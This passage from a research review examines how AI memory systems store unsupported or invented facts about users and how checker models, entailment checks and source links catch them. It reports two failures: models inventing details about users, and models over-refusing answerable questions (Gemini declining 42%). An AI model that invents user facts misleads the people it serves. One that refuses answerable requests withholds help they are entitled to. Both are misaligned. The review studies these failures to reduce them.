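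The label should have its own field in the record, because later summaries may drop wording such as "hopes to". Liu and Zhao tracked stored entries as models repeatedly rewrote them. When Gemma first extracted its entries, 15.8% misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real, and by the fourth round 78.1% did. The set of entries also changed between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

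### What the checks let through

Liu and Zhao collected 400 entries that memory systems had written from two sets of long conversations, HaluMem and LoCoMo. Of the 391 entries they could judge, 78 (20%) were unsupported or contradicted by the conversations. Language models produced most of the reference labels, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.0% of the labels they checked.

Three open models then decided which entries to admit. They first used the passages the memory system had linked to each entry, then a wider selection of up to 16 earlier passages. In a third version, the prompt also listed every fact and relation that had to be true.

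| Checking model | Evidence and method | Unsupported entries admitted (%) | Supported entries kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Linked passages | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history, part by part | 76.9 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Linked passages | 66.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history | 76.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history, part by part | 59.0 | 93.9 |
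| Llama 3.3 70B | Linked passages | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history, part by part | 88.5 | 97.4 |

Even the best of these checks admitted 59% of the unsupported entries. It would reduce their share of the memory from 20% to about 13.5%, but it would also reject 19 of the 313 good entries. The worst check would leave the unsupported share at nearly 19%.

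The researchers found one reason for this in a controlled test. Models accepted an invalid claim 65% to 88% of the time when related true facts surrounded it, but only 0% to 10% of the time when irrelevant passages replaced those facts. Sharon's real ambition and friends likewise make a model more likely to accept the false entry. Ha and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions they had no basis to answer. In two thirds of those cases, loosely related memories had made the question look answerable.

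*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a check in which the model that writes the memory also rates how well the source supports each entry. The model gives five ratings between 0 and 1, and the system saves the entry if their average is at least 0.7. This is a form of self-monitoring, but the model is shown the source when it rates the entry.

The researchers took facts from two collections of long conversations and made a false copy of each fact by changing one detail, such as replacing Sweden with Germany as the country someone had moved from. Half of the candidate entries were therefore false. With Qwen2.5-32B, the check reduced the share of admitted entries that were false to 34.1% on one collection and 36.7% on the other.

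The check behaved very differently on the two collections, even though the final percentages are similar. On the first, it kept 58% of the true facts and about 30% of the false ones, calculated from the published rates. On the second, it kept 93% of the true facts and about 54% of the false ones. A developer who saw only the final percentages would not know that the first memory had lost 42% of its true facts.

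On short synthetic texts, the false share fell to 1.2%, which Zhang and Li sensibly treat as an upper bound on performance. Even the tests on longer conversations were easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory and each false entry contradicted something the model could look up. An invented detail such as a minimalist flat is harder to catch because there is usually no stored fact that contradicts it.

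MirageBench's judge, Claude Opus 4.7, did much better than any of these checks did on realistic material. It is a stronger model than the ones Liu and Zhao or Zhang and Li used, but it also had an easier task because it compared only three short sentences instead of passages from months of conversation. Running it on Liu and Zhao's 391 entries would help show how much of the difference comes from the model.

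### Smaller checkers trained for the task

A check can use an *entailment checker* instead of a large general-purpose model. An entailment checker is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, first have a language model split a response into single claims. A checker with 435 million parameters, which needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory, then compares each claim with up to 31 passages of different lengths from the source:

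score for a claim = highest probability that any passage supports it − highest probability that any passage contradicts it

A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts scores near zero, and the method treats it as unsupported. This is the right result for an invented detail such as warm lighting.

The method beat other low-cost methods on three of four benchmarks. The four benchmarks covered news summaries, dialogue summaries, deliberately altered summaries and medical questions, but not claims about a user. The researchers also measured only whether the method flagged the right responses, whereas a memory system needs it to flag the right claims within a response.

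Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, built an entailment checker into a memory system. It compares each entry with the most relevant turn of the conversation and keeps the entry if it follows from that turn. Otherwise, the system checks each fact in the entry separately, and a language model corrects or discards those that fail. In their test on HaluMem, the check flagged 108 of 1,284 items written with GPT-4o mini (8.4%) and 348 of 2,199 written with Llama 3.1 8B (15.8%).

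Removing the check lowered memory accuracy slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of later questions that the system answered with false information rose more, from 17.4% to 21.4%. The full system takes about four model calls and 21 seconds per session, but it runs in the background.

The 94.7% probably doesn't cover the entries most likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues list the rival system Mem0 at 86.3%, which matches HaluMem's score for the facts Mem0 was supposed to record. HaluMem's score for everything Mem0 stored was 60.9%. If Yang and colleagues used the narrower score throughout, their results don't show how well the check removes surplus entries, where inventions are most likely.

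### What a link to the source can't establish

Provenance makes all of these checks easier, because the system can go straight to the relevant words. It also helps when a summary has lost something important. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". The paper's system, TierMem, links every summary to the original text and consults that text when the summary seems insufficient.

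On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always read the originals. Without the links, the system had to search the whole history for the right passage, and accuracy fell slightly, to 83.6%. These figures show that links help a system recover lost details, but they don't measure how often it invents new ones.

A link shows where a claim came from, but the source may not support the claim. ChatGPT's entry "User likes Nirvana" could link to the right message and still be a guess. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "attributable hallucination" for content that derives from a source but isn't supported by it.

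A claim can still come from the user's own words when its source link is missing or inadequate. Liu and Zhao found that the linked passages failed to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem entries. Other messages from earlier in the conversation supported about 60% of these entries. Deleting every entry with a weak link would therefore discard a lot that the user really said.

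Provenance also doesn't show that a claim is true. Joshi points out that a user may say something false or sarcastic, and the record will preserve it accurately. A claim can also go out of date. Another paper called *TRACE* (2026), on shared memory for groups of AI agents, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking.

Some researchers claim more for their designs than links to evidence can guarantee. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system in which every stored item has an origin label, a date and a pointer to evidence. Its "citation lock" restricts citations to items the model has opened and requires the model to decline to answer if it can't support every claim. Zhu and Wu conclude that "fabrication is structurally excluded".

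Software can enforce the first half of this rule, because it can record which items the model opened. For the second half, someone or something has to judge whether an item supports the sentence that cites it. For example, a model could open the entry about Alex's climbing trip and cite it for the claim that Alex wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure. The system answered 95.6% of questions correctly on one memory benchmark and 93.6% on another. These are excellent scores for finding stored information, but they don't measure invented claims.

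Checking is far more reliable against a log of events than against a conversation. Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 real shopping sessions in *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce*. Several of the researchers work for Rezolve AI, which sells shopping assistants. Their software replays the log to work out what is in the customer's cart and whether checkout has started, then compares the assistant's claims with the result.

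Without access to the log, four models made unsupported claims of this kind in up to 8.5% of cases. When the prompt included a summary of the log, they were right 99.5% to 100% of the time and gave an answer in 84% to 99% of cases. The prompt already contained the correct state, so this mainly shows that models can repeat a fact they were just given. That ability is still useful to a shop, but such logs don't record personal details like whether a customer is single or likes indie rock.

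Carvalho and colleagues also showed checked and unchecked responses to 42 people, whom they recruited from the company and their own contacts. Participants judged 66% of the checked responses factually correct, compared with 43% of the unchecked ones. The result reversed in one scenario, where 71% accepted a response with a false statement about checkout and only 29% accepted the corrected version. The researchers suggest that the error was hard to notice because the rest of the response was accurate. People could miss an invented detail in a mostly accurate dating profile for the same reason.

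### Why the answer needs its own check

Models in MirageBench invent details even though the prompt contains only true facts in each user's own words. Removing invented details from stored memories keeps them from reappearing in later answers, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing new ones in the next letter.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models extract memories from long series of conversations, keep them up to date and use them to answer questions. The benchmark's reference memories trace back to the dialogue, and reviewers checked them against it. When given the right reference memories, the models answered about 91% of questions correctly on average. When they had to build and search their own memories, the average fell to 57.4% for the four proprietary models and 47.7% for the 16 open ones.

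Some correct answers also had no support in the memories the model had retrieved, from 4.0% of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 27.4% for the small Qwen3-4B. These answers were right without evidence, like the guess that Alex reads science fiction, and an ordinary accuracy score would count them as successes.

A system can at least avoid presenting stored guesses as facts. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a check that runs before each answer. A model labels each retrieved memory with details such as whom it concerns and how certain it is, and decides whether it suits the current question. Ordinary code then sorts the memories into separate channels, including one for uncertain context, or leaves them out.

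This still leaves the sentences the model adds while writing. The only way to catch them is to compare the finished answer with the user's words, claim by claim. Zhang and Li's faster version, which asks a single yes-or-no question, takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per claim. The average MirageBench recommendation letter contains about 15 claims, so checking a letter would take less than half a second, plus the time to list the claims. But the faster version works best on short, clearly structured sources and less well on long conversations.

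### What strict checking removes

Sun and colleagues call the conflict between personalisation and faithfulness fundamental. They argue that because only about a quarter of claims are grounded, eliminating over-inference would eliminate personalisation. Their argument overlooks their own category of reasonable inferences, which don't count as over-inference.

An average MirageBench answer makes about 13 claims about the user, and nearly eight would remain if the unsupported ones were deleted. A check that accepted only what the user had stated would leave three or four, or fewer than three in a description of the user's home. Most of the avoidable loss comes from rejecting every inference as a fabrication.

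Entailment checkers are particularly likely to make this mistake. Watching anime at 4am one night doesn't prove that someone is a night owl, so a strict checker would group that inference with the invented houseplants. A better system would use the checker to flag claims for review, then decide separately which are sensible enough to keep as guesses.

More thorough checking can also reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took entries that the conversations supported and asked the checking models to confirm up to four additional points, all of them true. With four extra points, the share of entries admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen. Each extra point was another that the model could fail to confirm, even though the entry and its evidence stayed the same.

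Excessive caution also makes models less useful. In another version of the shopping test, the models had no log but could reply that they didn't know. They were right 92% to 99% of the time when they answered, but they answered in only 15% to 27% of cases. In DyadMem, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of unsupported correct answers but declined 42% of the questions, even though all of them were answerable. GLM-5.2 had a share of 5.5% and declined only 11%, so a model can stay close to its evidence without refusing as often as Gemini did.

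How strictly a system checks profile entries should depend on the harm a mistake could do. Dropping an invented houseplant loses nothing the user said, but dropping a real peanut allergy because its link pointed to the wrong message could make the next restaurant suggestion dangerous. Asking the user about a doubtful entry on health, money or family is worth the interruption. Most other guesses can stay out of permanent memory until the user says something that confirms them.

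When a guess would improve an answer, the assistant can say what the guess is based on. For example, "You were up at 4am watching anime, so a late screening might suit you" is still personal, and the user can see which part they said and which part the assistant inferred.
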